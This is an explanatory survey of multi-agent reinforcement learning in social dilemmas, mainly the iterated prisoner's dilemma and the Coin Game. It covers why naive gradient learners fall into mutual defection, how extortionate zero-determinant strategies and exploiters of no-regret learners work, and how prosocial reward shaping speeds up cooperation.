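# Faster learning of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its robustness to exploitation

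## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and how speed and exploitation are measured

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to the rewards it receives. When every agent has its own reward, the group often settles into an outcome that is worse for all of its members than cooperation would be. Researchers have proposed many learning algorithms that reach cooperation more reliably or sooner. Such an algorithm is of limited use if a co-player (any other agent in the game, called an "opponent" in many papers) can profit by refusing to cooperate, so speed and exploitation should be assessed together.

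### Policies, values and gradients

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s at each step, picks an action u and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and u. This set-up is a Markov decision process. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the expected return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

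The value function V(s) is that expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Q(s, u) is the expected return when the agent first takes action u and follows π afterwards. The advantage A(s, u) = Q(s, u) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in state s.

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, say) in the direction that most rapidly raises the expected return J:

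∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, u) ∇ log π(u | s) ]

In practice the agent plays for a while and then makes the actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write the formula with Q in place of A. Subtracting V from Q to get A leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy.

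### Shared rewards and social dilemmas

In a game, each agent's reward depends on what all the agents do. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most reward while the others' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the reinforcement learning equivalent, which is that one more step of policy improvement by any single agent would change nothing.

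If all agents receive the same reward, none has a reason to act against the group, but they still have to coordinate. When two plans are equally good, different agents may follow different plans. A single team score also doesn't show which agents earned it, so some learn to do nothing. Du and colleagues use football to illustrate how shared interests can give way to conflict. A team that only wants to win has a shared reward. A personal bonus for each goal gives players a reason to shoot when they should pass. If a rival manager offers a much larger bribe to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's interest directly opposes the team's.

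That last situation is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below, with the agent's listed first, come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
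| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round. It gives each agent −2, although mutual cooperation would give each −1.

Self-interested learners can fail to cooperate even when their interests are nearly identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent chose lower (2 each for a tie). If both choose 7, both earn 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and earn 2. They note that typical learning algorithms,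 such as gradient ascent and Q-learning (which learns the Q values directly), would converge to that outcome.

### What repetition changes

When the same agents meet repeatedly, a policy can depend on past moves. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the policy of an agent that remembers only the last round can be described by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. One such policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the co-player's previous move.

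Retaliation can sustain cooperation only if agents are patient enough. Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth −1/(1 − γ) to each. A defector gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a discounted total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ 1/2, and tit-for-tat has the same threshold with these payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses different payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects), for which the threshold is still 1/2 for grim trigger but rises to 2/3 for tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat punishes for only one round.

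Above the threshold, cooperation is one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. By the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each agent more than −2 (the level a co-player can force on it by defecting) can be sustained by some equilibrium. In the IPD, these include −1 each, as well as lopsided payoffs in which one agent averages almost −0.5 while the other gets barely more than −2. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game conveys almost nothing without saying which one. The learning algorithm strongly influences which equilibrium they reach. Impatience does not explain the usual failure to cooperate, since Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 and their ordinary gradient learners still ended close to −2 per round.

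Many of the same researchers also use the Coin Game, where cooperating takes more than choosing between two actions, as in the IPD. A red and a blue agent move around a grid containing one coin of random colour at a random position. When an agent picks up the coin, a new one appears. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. When both agents take every coin they can reach, half the coins they take are the wrong colour, and each agent's expected total is 0. Both have a positive expected total if each takes only its own colour. To cooperate, an agent must learn to move, to tell the colours apart, and to leave the other agent's coins even though taking one would earn a point. There is no formula for the exact return of a pair of neural-network policies in this game, so the agents have to estimate their gradients from play.

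### How naive learning destroys cooperation

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. But when both agents learn, each agent's target changes whenever the other updates, so the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold.

A model with two numbers shows the damage. In each round of the IPD the co-player cooperates with probability y. The agent copies the co-player's last cooperative move with probability a and otherwise defects, so it cooperates in a fraction ay of all rounds. In the payoff table, each act of cooperation costs the one who performs it 1 point and brings the other 2, starting from −2. The average payoffs per round are therefore

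agent: −2 + 2y − ay

co-player: −2 + (2a − 1)y

The agent's payoff changes with a at the rate −y, which is negative as long as the co-player ever cooperates, so naive learning always lowers a. The co-player's payoff changes with y at the rate 2a − 1, so the co-player gains from cooperating only while a is above 1/2.

Suppose the agents start at a = 0.6 and y = 0.5, where the co-player does have a reason to cooperate more. Both agents update at the same time, each moving by a tenth of its gradient, and y cannot fall below zero.

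| Update | a | y | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.30 | −1.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | −1.17 | −2.16 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | −1.54 | −2.18 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

For a few updates the agent gains by reciprocating less. By then a has fallen below 1/2, the co-player's gradient has changed sign, and y starts to fall. At the fourteenth update the co-player stops cooperating entirely. The gradient of a is then zero, and neither update rule can restart cooperation. If the agent had kept a at 0.6, the co-player would have reached full cooperation in 25 updates, and the agent would have received −0.6 per round. The co-player would have received only −1.8, which is a mild case of extortion, meaning that the agent makes cooperation the co-player's best response but keeps most of the gains from it. The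 naive gradient omits the effect of a on the co-player's future y.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the general rule behind this. Let b be the benefit of a cooperative act to its recipient and c its cost. A co-player's reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. A gradient learner raises its own cooperation if the co-player's reciprocity exceeds c/b and lowers it otherwise. Here c/b is 1/2. The agent's reciprocity is a and the co-player's is zero, so the agent never has an incentive to reciprocate.

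The collapse into mutual defection is well established for pairs of selfish learners, but large populations can avoid it. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents, each following the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. With one common learning rate, all the agents ended up defecting. With learning rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39, the population converged on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best possible. Cooperation recovered because the slow learners still had high reciprocity when the fast ones had already stopped forgiving. Small random noise in the updates also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, though an isolated pair of noisy learners still fell into mutual defection. Populations of only ten agents gave mixed results. Most algorithms proposed for learning cooperation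 are meant for two agents, or a handful, where this escape from defection is unreliable at best.

### Which outcome counts as optimal cooperation

In a social dilemma, optimal cooperation means the joint behaviour that maximises a chosen measure of common welfare, whereas an agent on its own has one best value to aim for. The usual measure is the sum of rewards, or equivalently the average. An egalitarian measure is the reward of the worst-off agent. Some studies also report the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. It suits neither the IPD nor the Coin Game very well, because its formula divides by the mean reward, which is negative in the IPD and zero when both agents play the Coin Game greedily.

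In the IPD, the sum and the worst-off measure are both highest when both agents always cooperate, but they can differ widely on other outcomes. With a = 1/2 and y = 1 in the two-parameter model, the agent gets −0.5 and the co-player −2, for a sum of −2.5. Mutual defection sums to −4 and full cooperation to −2, so the sum is three quarters of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. The worst-off measure shows no improvement, since the co-player gets exactly what it would get under mutual defection. A cooperation score based only on total reward can thus hide the fact that one side takes all the gains.

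Du and colleagues found that studies of mixed-motive games generally report total reward but have few other measures in common. Most add measures specific to one task, such as the share of an agent's collected coins that match its own colour.

### What "faster" can mean

Claims of faster learning refer to at least three quantities, and an algorithm can improve one while worsening another.

One measure of speed is the number of interactions, meaning the rounds or episodes agents play before they cooperate. This matters most when interactions are hard to collect, as with human partners. Learning curves that count updates can mislead because one update may use many episodes. Foerster and colleagues, for example, used batches of 4,000 episodes in the version of their method that learns from sampled play, so a hundred updates take 400,000 episodes.

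Speed can also be measured by computation. In the IPD with one round of memory, a formula gives both agents' returns from their ten probabilities, so a learner can follow exact gradients without playing any rounds. Its computation then goes into derivatives, and methods that anticipate a co-player's learning need second or higher derivatives. Such a learner uses no interactions, but we can't infer from this how many it would need in a game without a formula.

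The remaining sense of speed is reliability, the share of training runs that end in cooperation. It counts as speed because a failed run has to start again. Foerster and colleagues repeated each IPD experiment 50 times and reported how often the agents finished with tit-for-tat. If one algorithm took 1,000 episodes per run and succeeded in 20% of runs, it would need 5,000 episodes per success on average. Another that took 3,000 episodes per run but succeeded in 80% would need only 3,750. This calculation applies only if someone can recognise a failed run and restart both agents, which is realistic in a laboratory but much less so when the agents have separate owners.

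Comparisons between algorithms also need to use the same conditions. Garrido-Merchán points out that if an experiment finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6, the difference reflects the threshold of 1/2, not the algorithm. Likewise, a policy without memory cannot retaliate, so comparing it with one that has memory tests what the policies can express, not how they learn. An experiment that stops too early can also record a failure where cooperation would have emerged later. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, even the population that eventually cooperated first went through a long phase with almost no forgiveness, and its members did not all reach maximal reciprocity until update 5,800.

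### Four tests of exploitation

Exploitation means gaining at a cooperative agent's expense by not cooperating in return. Whether an agent counts as exploited can depend on the baseline used to measure its loss. When one agent defects against a cooperator in a single round, the defector gains 1 point and the cooperator loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, the cooperator loses only 1.

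The simplest test pairs the agent with a fixed defector. Tit-for-tat gets −3 in the first round and −2 from then on, so it loses only 1 point in total relative to mutual defection, however long the game lasts. An agent that always cooperates loses 1 point in every round. Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios, tests trained agents more broadly by placing them among many kinds of unfamiliar agents. A fixed defector doesn't search for weaknesses, so testing against one can miss them. For example, a variant of tit-for-tat that defects only after two defections in a row loses 2 points in total against a constant defector, and appears almost as safe. But a co-player that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the variant's punishment, and averages −0.5 per round while the variant averages −2.

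A second kind of test, in which researchers freeze the trained policy and let a co-player learn against it, would reveal that flaw. Because the policy no longer changes, the co-player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and in small games researchers can compute the co-player's best response exactly. Garrido-Merchán does this for tit-for-tat with only two states. The alternating co-player also shows why researchers need to state the baseline, since the patient agent's −2 is no loss compared with mutual defection but a loss of one point per round compared with mutual cooperation.

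However, freezing an agent stops its learning, and its weakness may lie in how it learns. In the two-parameter model, a policy with a = 0.6 leads a learning co-player to full cooperation if it is frozen, but ends in mutual defection if it keeps learning naively. Evaluation therefore also needs runs in which both agents learn at once. The results of these runs depend on both algorithms, their starting points and their learning rates, so a good score can't be credited to one agent alone. Garrido-Merchán makes the same objection to the common practice of reporting an agent's return against the partners it trained with.

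The hardest test uses an exploiter, an agent built or trained to earn as much as possible against one particular agent or algorithm. It can accept a lower payoff now to change what its victim learns later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports such an experiment with language models. Agents trained to influence a co-player's learning exploited co-players with a range of initial policies, averaging 3.97 points per round in the IPD (on a different payoff scale from the one above). These agents reduced their own cooperation faster when the co-player was more cooperative at the start.

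Good results against other learners therefore do not show that an agent can resist exploitation. Foerster and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate gradient learner could exploit their method and found that it gained nothing, but they left exploiters that use global search to future work. An agent that loses to an adversary trained specially against it may still cooperate well with everyone it is likely to meet. Outside small games, researchers can only approximate the best response to an agent by training one, so a failed attack may mean either that the agent is robust or that the attacker needed more training.

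## How an agent that keeps learning can be exploited

If an agent always moves towards its best response, a co-player can choose which best response the agent reaches. In the two-parameter model of the IPD, the agent gains by cooperating more whenever the co-player's reciprocity a is above 1/2. Suppose the co-player stops learning and holds a at 0.55. A naive agent then raises its cooperation rate y a little at every update until y reaches 1. At that point the co-player averages −0.55 per round and the agent −1.9, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them −1.

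The co-player makes no mistake at any single step. With a fixed at 0.55, full cooperation is its best response, and the resulting payoff of −1.9 is slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection. But its update rule ignores the possibility that the agent would offer better terms if the co-player refused these.

Harsher terms take longer to impose because they leave the co-player with a smaller gradient. The figures below again start at y = 0.5, with the co-player moving by a tenth of its gradient.

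| Fixed a | Updates until full cooperation | Agent's final payoff | Co-player's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.55 | 50 | −0.55 | −1.90 |
| 0.51 | 250 | −0.51 | −1.98 |

When a = 0.55, the extorting agent earns less than the mutual cooperation payoff until the nineteenth update. Extortion is therefore worthwhile only if the agent expects to keep meeting the same learner for some time.

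### Zero-determinant strategies

Extortion does not depend on the simplifications of this model. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that an agent that remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the co-player does. They called these policies zero-determinant strategies because the derivation sets a determinant to zero.

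A shorter argument gives the same result. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the long-run fractions of rounds with each result, the agent's move first, and let p(CC) and so on be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after each. The agent cooperates in a fraction v(CC) + v(CD) of all rounds. Over a long game, this must equal the rate at which it cooperates in the rounds that follow, so

v(CC)[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)p(DC) + v(DD)p(DD) = 0

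The agent alone controls the four numbers that multiply the fractions. Suppose it sets each of them to α times its own payoff for that result, plus β times the co-player's payoff, plus a constant γ. The equation then reads

α × (agent's average score) + β × (co-player's average score) + γ = 0

The co-player can change the fractions, but the equation still holds. It holds even if the co-player has a longer memory, because the argument doesn't depend on how the co-player chooses its moves.

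To extort its co-player, the agent makes its own gain over the mutual defection payoff χ times the co-player's gain. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. They use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defects. The strategy for χ = 3 is as follows.

| Last round | Agent's gain | Co-player's gain | Agent's gain − 3 × co-player's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating |
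|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds 1 to the number before it in the CC and CD rows, where the agent has just cooperated. Any divisor of 13 or more would keep the probabilities between 0 and 1.

Against a co-player that always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. If v is the fraction of rounds that are CC, then

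v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v)

which gives v = 7/11. The agent averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the co-player 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11, in the ratio 3 to 1. The ratio survives other behaviour. A co-player that cooperates at random half the time gets 1.52 and leaves the agent with 2.56, while one that always defects holds both to 1. So the co-player can raise its own score only by raising the agent's three times as much.

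The fixed policy in the two-parameter model is also a zero-determinant strategy. Its extortion factor is (2 − a)/(2a − 1), which is 14.5 at a = 0.55. At a = 1 the policy is tit-for-tat and the factor is 1, so tit-for-tat guarantees equal long-run scores. As the extortion factor χ grows without limit in Press and Dyson's game, the agent's best score approaches 13/3 and the co-player's falls to 1, so the co-player loses its reason to cooperate.

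Whether a learner gives in to extortion depends on the path its learning takes. Press and Dyson simulated an extortion strategy with factor 5 against a co-player that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. They ran ten versions, which differed in how easily each of the co-player's four probabilities could change. In all ten, the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens, but none of their many other runs got stuck. Training can also produce extortion without anyone working out the algebra. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, mention that one such method, Meta-Value Learning, extorts naive learners in the IPD.

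### How far an exploiter can push a no-regret learner

An exploiter that changes its strategy over time can sometimes earn more than one that uses a fixed zero-determinant strategy. The theory of no-regret learning shows which learners can be exploited this way.

Let w(b, c) be the learner's payoff when it plays b and its co-player plays c. After T rounds of actual play (b₁, c₁), …, (b_T, c_T), the learner's regret is the amount by which its best single action would have beaten what it did:

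regret = max over actions b of Σ [w(b, cₜ) − w(bₜ, cₜ)]

An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret per round tends to zero against every co-player. Swap regret uses a stricter comparison. For each action, it asks whether some replacement would have done better in just those rounds where the learner played that action:

swap regret = max over replacement rules f of Σ [w(f(bₜ), cₜ) − w(bₜ, cₜ)]

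The Stackelberg value is the highest average payoff an agent can get by committing in advance to one action, or one random mixture of actions, when the co-player best-responds to that commitment. If the co-player has several best responses, it is assumed to choose the one that is best for the agent.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an exploiter can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated action. It does this by playing roughly its Stackelberg strategy in every round, over enough rounds. The exploiter can do no better than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret, if a no-regret learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

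The ceiling does not hold for mean-based learners with three or more actions. A mean-based learner almost always plays an action whose total past payoff is the highest or close to it. Standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are mean-based. Deng and colleagues show this failure with a small game, given here with 0.1 in place of a quantity that shrinks in their proof. The exploiter chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

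| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants the payoff of 2 that it gets when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the exploiter gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right, and it always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

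Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, and the totals for Left, Middle and Right reach 50, −500 and 0. The exploiter then switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 point per round, so after 50 more rounds Right takes the lead. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is −450 and would take the rest of the game to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the exploiter collects 900 points, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

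The learner's total is 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 more point in each round where it played Right. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a no-swap-regret learner avoids this exploitation. For each action it plays, such a learner keeps a separate record of how all the actions would have done in those rounds. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle is ahead after one round, so the losses from the Top phase no longer count against Middle.

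Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if an algorithm lacks it, there is some game in which an exploiter can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value. The paper proves this for a broader class of games that includes ordinary ones.

The learner's loss can differ from the exploiter's profit. In the example, the learner would also have earned 0 by playing Right against an even mixture of Top and Bottom, but it would have earned 0.1 per round against constant Top. The loss can be total in other settings. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) recounts an earlier result in which an auctioneer takes a mean-based bidder's whole surplus. It also cites contract problems in which both sides do better when the learner can be manipulated.

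Because of such cases, they look for Pareto-optimal algorithms rather than a single best one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible exploiter and clearly better against some. They describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint actions that an exploiter can bring about by playing against it. Once the learner has committed to an algorithm, the exploiter picks the item it likes best from the menu. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu and are Pareto-optimal, but multiplicative weights and related algorithms are not Pareto-optimal in large classes of games. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and a learner with a good guess about its co-player's payoffs could choose one whose menu adds outcomes that suit them both.

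### What the guarantee means in a social dilemma

In the IPD, the value of these guarantees depends on what counts as an action. If each action is a single move, every cooperative move adds 1 point of regret, because regret is calculated with the co-player's moves held fixed, and defecting would have earned 1 point more. A no-regret learner of this kind ends up defecting in almost every round, even against tit-for-tat, so nobody can exploit it, but it never sustains cooperation.

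If the learner instead chooses a policy for a whole match, both cooperation and extortion become possible. Suppose it either cooperates or defects throughout each match, while the exploiter sets a. The exploiter's Stackelberg value is −0.5, which it gets by committing to a = 1/2 if the tie is broken in its favor. Low swap regret would keep the exploiter from earning more than −0.5, but the fixed policy at a = 0.55 already earns −0.55. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), an exploiter facing a no-swap-regret learner can do no better in the long run than play its Stackelberg strategy every round. Here, that means extorting the learner permanently. Theorists call such a learner non-manipulable because the exploiter gains nothing extra by varying its play, however unfairly the two sides divide the gains.

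Two such learners also have a reason to abandon their algorithms. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that a player who gives up no-swap-regret learning while the other continues can secure its Stackelberg value. The pair is therefore stable only if each player already earns about its Stackelberg value. Suppose both choose from a finite list of IPD policies that includes full cooperation and the policy with a = 0.55. Each then has a Stackelberg value of at least −0.55. They can't both earn that, because no outcome gives the two together more than −2. At least one would gain by turning to extortion, so the pair is not a learning equilibrium (a set of learning algorithms from which no agent gains by switching to another).

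Even the Stackelberg value can take a long time to become a limit on the exploiter's average payoff. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the learner gains only a small amount ε by choosing the action that leaves the exploiter with nothing. If the learner's average swap regret is r ≤ ε, the exploiter can still average r/ε. With ε = 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 per round lets the exploiter average half a point per round. Since no algorithm reaches zero swap regret in a finite game, a learner with an excellent guarantee can still lose a good deal before the guarantee takes effect.

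The protection also weakens when there are several learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on a marketplace whose owner tries to profit from their algorithms. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its behaviour, because the sellers choose independently and can't randomise together. They construct algorithms that prevent this when all the learners use them, but the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also show that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can prevent it in general. More complex two-player games also need guarantees other than low swap regret. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) constructs a different non-manipulable algorithm for players with budgets. For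 a broader class of games, called polytope games, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) obtains non-manipulability from a stronger measure, profile swap regret.

### Extortioners against each other, and co-players that refuse

When two players both use the factor-3 extortion strategy, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so neither profits from extortion and both score 1. If both keep learning, though, mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.

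This limits how far extortion can spread. Suppose factor-3 extortioners and unconditional cooperators meet at random in a large population. An extortioner earns 3.73 against a cooperator and 1 against another extortioner, while a cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 1.91 against an extortioner. Extortioners do better until they make up 4/9 of the population, at which point everyone averages about 2.52, well below the 3 of mutual cooperation. Extortioners fare even worse when other strategies can enter. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that they fail in all but very small populations and that selection replaces them with generous zero-determinant strategies. A generous player also enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs, but measures it from the mutual cooperation payoff and bears the larger share of any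 shortfall. Consistent with this, *The Art of War* cites a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are unstable in general, but can succeed if their users recognise whom they face and treat their own kind differently. An exploiter that picks its victims, or that exists in only one copy, largely avoids the losses from playing against its own kind.

The victim can also refuse the extortioner's terms by defecting permanently. Against the factor-3 strategy, this lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusal makes sense if the extortioner might respond by lowering its demand. If the extortioner's policy is fixed, the victim loses payoff and gains nothing. A naive learner never refuses, because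 its gradient always points towards accepting.

People do sometimes refuse to give in to extortion. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) summarises an experiment in which extortioners outscored every human they faced but earned less than generous players did. In a later experiment, reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), human subjects played against computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than the mutual cooperation payoff. This is roughly what one would expect from Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in punishing a program that can't learn from it.

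### Which learning rules survive selection

Naive learners are easy to extort, so one might expect competition to weed them out. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having learning rules compete over a longer timescale than the policies they produce. Its selfish learner tries small random changes to its memory-one policy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. The study paired two such learners 100,000 times from random starting policies, in a game whose payoffs are those of the −1, −2, −3, 0 dilemma plus a constant. Only about 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation.

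The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly keeps changes that raise the sum of the players' payoffs when those payoffs are close, and gives more weight to changes that shrink the difference when they are not. If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so this learner begins to cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. Its policy drifts until cooperation becomes the selfish co-player's best response, and the co-player then learns to cooperate. Most such pairs ended in cooperation, even though only one player used the new rule. An extortioner also steers a selfish learner by making cooperation its best response, but the weight this rule gives to shrinking payoff differences keeps the division roughly equal.

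Selection favoured the new rule only when learning rules changed much more slowly than policies. When both changed at a similar pace, selfish learning won, probably because a team learner loses reward on its first cooperative moves, before its co-player has adapted. The contest also compared only two particular rules, and no exploiter searched for weaknesses in either. It is therefore evidence that the new rule is a good partner for ordinary learners, but weaker evidence that the rule is secure against exploitation.

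Strategies that infer a co-player's type can also do well. The Bayesian Reciprocator, described in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), updates its beliefs about whether a co-player is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. It identifies selfish players quickly but takes longer to tell altruists from reciprocators. In evolutionary simulations, it made up more than half of the population under some combinations of game length and error rate.

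Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, ask a more basic question, which is how closely a learner should follow its payoffs at all. In their main model, two players repeatedly face a one-shot game. At each step, one of them considers switching to its other action and does so with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain))

where the gain is the improvement in its payoff if the co-player's action stays the same. With β = 0 the player tosses a coin, and with a very large β it switches only when switching pays. Couto and colleagues let β itself evolve over many generations.

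In most one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the learners' sensitivity, β, rose without limit. The more sensitive learner defected more often and earned more than its co-player, but average payoffs fell as the whole population became more sensitive. A single round leaves no room for reciprocity, so learners gained nothing by influencing their co-players. The exceptions were games where the temptation to defect against a cooperator was small. In those games, occasional cooperation made the co-player more likely to cooperate, and β settled at a finite value.

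Noise was an advantage more often in the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of its co-player. In one example, both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator 0.1, so each player would prefer to be the lone defector. Suppose a noisy player has β = 2 and a sensitive player has β = 16. When the noisy player is the lone cooperator, it switches to defection with probability 0.45 whenever it gets to revise, because it would lose only 0.1. Both players then defect, and the sensitive player soon switches to cooperation. When the noisy player is the lone defector, it would lose 0.5 by switching, so it does so with probability only 0.27. Over time, the pair spends more rounds in the outcome that the noisy player prefers. In the evolving population, β stopped rising at about 5.6, and neither more sensitive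 nor noisier learners could then invade.

The noisy player has no plan to influence anyone, but it profits for the same reason as the agent that holds a at 0.55. Its co-player responds to payoffs more reliably and so makes the concessions. Couto and colleagues found finite values of β under four other learning rules, mostly in games with more than one equilibrium, which can include repeated dilemmas. When the players chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, β could rise without limit, settle at a finite value or split the population into sharp and noisy learners, depending on how much the players valued future rounds.

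## Speeding up cooperation by changing rewards or starting values

A designer who trains every agent can remove a social dilemma by rewarding each agent with the sum of all the agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative move raises this sum by 1, because the other agent gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1, whatever the other agent does. An agent that learns from the sum therefore always has a reason to cooperate more.

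In the two-parameter model, the summed payoff per round is −4 + (1 + a)y, which grows with both a and y. If the agents start from the earlier values of a = 0.6 and y = 0.5, and each again moves by a tenth of its gradient, now taken on this sum, both parameters reach 1 in six updates. Naive learners starting from the same values ended in permanent defection.

Agents don't have to weigh all rewards equally for this to work. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

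(1 − w) × own reward + w × co-player's reward

With w = 1/2, this is half the sum. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma changes it by 3w − 1, so cooperation is the better move when w is above 1/3.

An agent trained on the sum has no reason to learn retaliation, because its training partners cooperate and punishing them would only lower the sum. Against a selfish agent that always defects, it gets −3 per round and the defector gets 0, for a sum of −3. If it defected too, the sum would fall to −4. So even if it keeps learning from the sum, its gradient favours cooperation, and its losses continue for as long as the game lasts. Summed-reward agents also lose in the Negotiation Game, a bargaining task covered later.

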